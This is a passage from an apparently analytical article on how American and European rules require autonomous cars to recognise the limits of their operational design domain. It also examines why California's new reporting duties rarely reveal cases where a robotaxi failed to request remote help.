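On paper, many rules require a car to recognise its limits. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for a given use and environment. Koopman and Widen explain that the standard covers the risk of the vehicle as a whole, lists many points to consider about the operational design domain (ODD), and leaves the developer to define "safe" in the safety case. Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to include keeping the car inside its ODD and responding acceptably when an unforeseen event forces it out at short notice. An estimate of missed requests would fit naturally into the safety case, and an assessor could ask for one.

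European law is more direct. Under EU, German and Swiss rules, the automated driving system (ADS) is expected to recognise technical faults and the limits of its ODD, according to Kröger and Brettin (2026) in *Automated vehicles*. When it reaches a limit or gets stuck, it must stop the car safely. Under the EU rules, a fully automated car may then move off only after its own checks, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Under German law, the remote operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and suggests another if the stationary car requests one. Swiss law is stricter about who may take over the controls, allowing only a driver at the scene to move a car that cannot free itself.

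A car that fails to recognise the edge of its ODD would therefore fall short of these rules, even if nobody is hurt. But the operator's duties that Kröger and Brettin describe begin after the car has stopped, so they do not help to find cars that failed to stop. Kröger and Brettin also list nearly 30 reasons for stopping, including events "beyond imagination", but a car can stop for one of these only if its software detects a problem.

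Standards for remote staff are less settled. Kröger and Brettin point to British requirements for remote operators, published by BSI. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman thinks the American industry's guidance needs a lot of work and argues that assistants do play a part in safety. He offers a list of roles as a starting point for a possible SAE standard. The list separates a supervisor from a "decider" who answers questions.

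### What American regulators collect

Markey's office found that no federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States. According to the California State Assembly's June 2026 briefing, autonomous-vehicle companies reported 927 crashes in 12 months under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The order gives regulators a record of missed requests that end in a crash, but it doesn't require companies to report a car that drives through a closed lane without crashing.

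California went further on 28 April 2026, when it approved new rules that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as the most comprehensive in the nation. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must define its ODD and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. Software can enforce a boundary on a map quite reliably. For weather, the certification relies on the car's ability to recognize conditions outside its ODD, which is in doubt, although the company must at least describe how the car identifies conditions bad enough to make it stop.

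The cars also need a communication link through which they can "seek and receive" remote support, but the deployment rules do not specify when a car should seek it. The company must continuously monitor the link and the vehicle's status, which would reveal a failed sensor but not necessarily that the car has misread a street. Remote assistants must have training, a driving licence and the ability to immobilise the car. California's definition of an assistant includes someone who alerts the ADS that it needs to stop, so assistants may act without being asked, but the definition does not require anyone to watch for situations where the car needs to stop.

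The new reporting duties mostly concern cars that stop. Companies must report "immobilizations" every quarter. These are cases in which a car stands in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away, in person or remotely. A car that requests advice and then drives on does not count. By Waymo's figures, only about 60 of the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut would have counted.

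California has dropped its disengagement reports. These covered only vehicles under testing permits and could be hard to interpret, as Waymo's 2020 figures show. But they included cases where a test driver took over for safety, and some of those were the closest thing in any public record to a missed request. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a system failure, which may leave out those where the system was working but misinterpreted the road.

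They also report hard braking during testing on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. They must name the objects that triggered the braking. A cluster of hard stops for pedestrians would suggest that the car recognises them too late, but if the car never brakes for a pedestrian, there is no hard-braking event to report.

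Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the State Assembly's briefing, the notice carries no specified penalty. By contrast, California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). This fine is reasonable after the ambulance delay in San Francisco, but the fine and the immobilisation reports together give companies a stronger reason to avoid unnecessary stops than to avoid missed requests. The DMV can still restrict a permit when dangers that the cars fail to recognise become visible enough, as it did when it barred Waymo from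 freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes a bill by state senator Dave Cortese that would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. A lower limit could speed up replies but would not reduce missed requests.

None of these reports would routinely reveal a missed request. The California DMV's power to demand information comes closest. After a credible report from the public or another agency, the DMV can require a company to identify "all incidents of the type described", with video and the software version. After a collision or a police notice, it can also ask for camera footage that shows which objects the car was tracking, which would help show whether the car failed to perceive a pedestrian or misjudged one. The rules give examples of what the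 DMV may demand, and the log of requests for help is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. If the DMV asked for that log with every police notice, it would learn whether the car had requested help before it broke the law.
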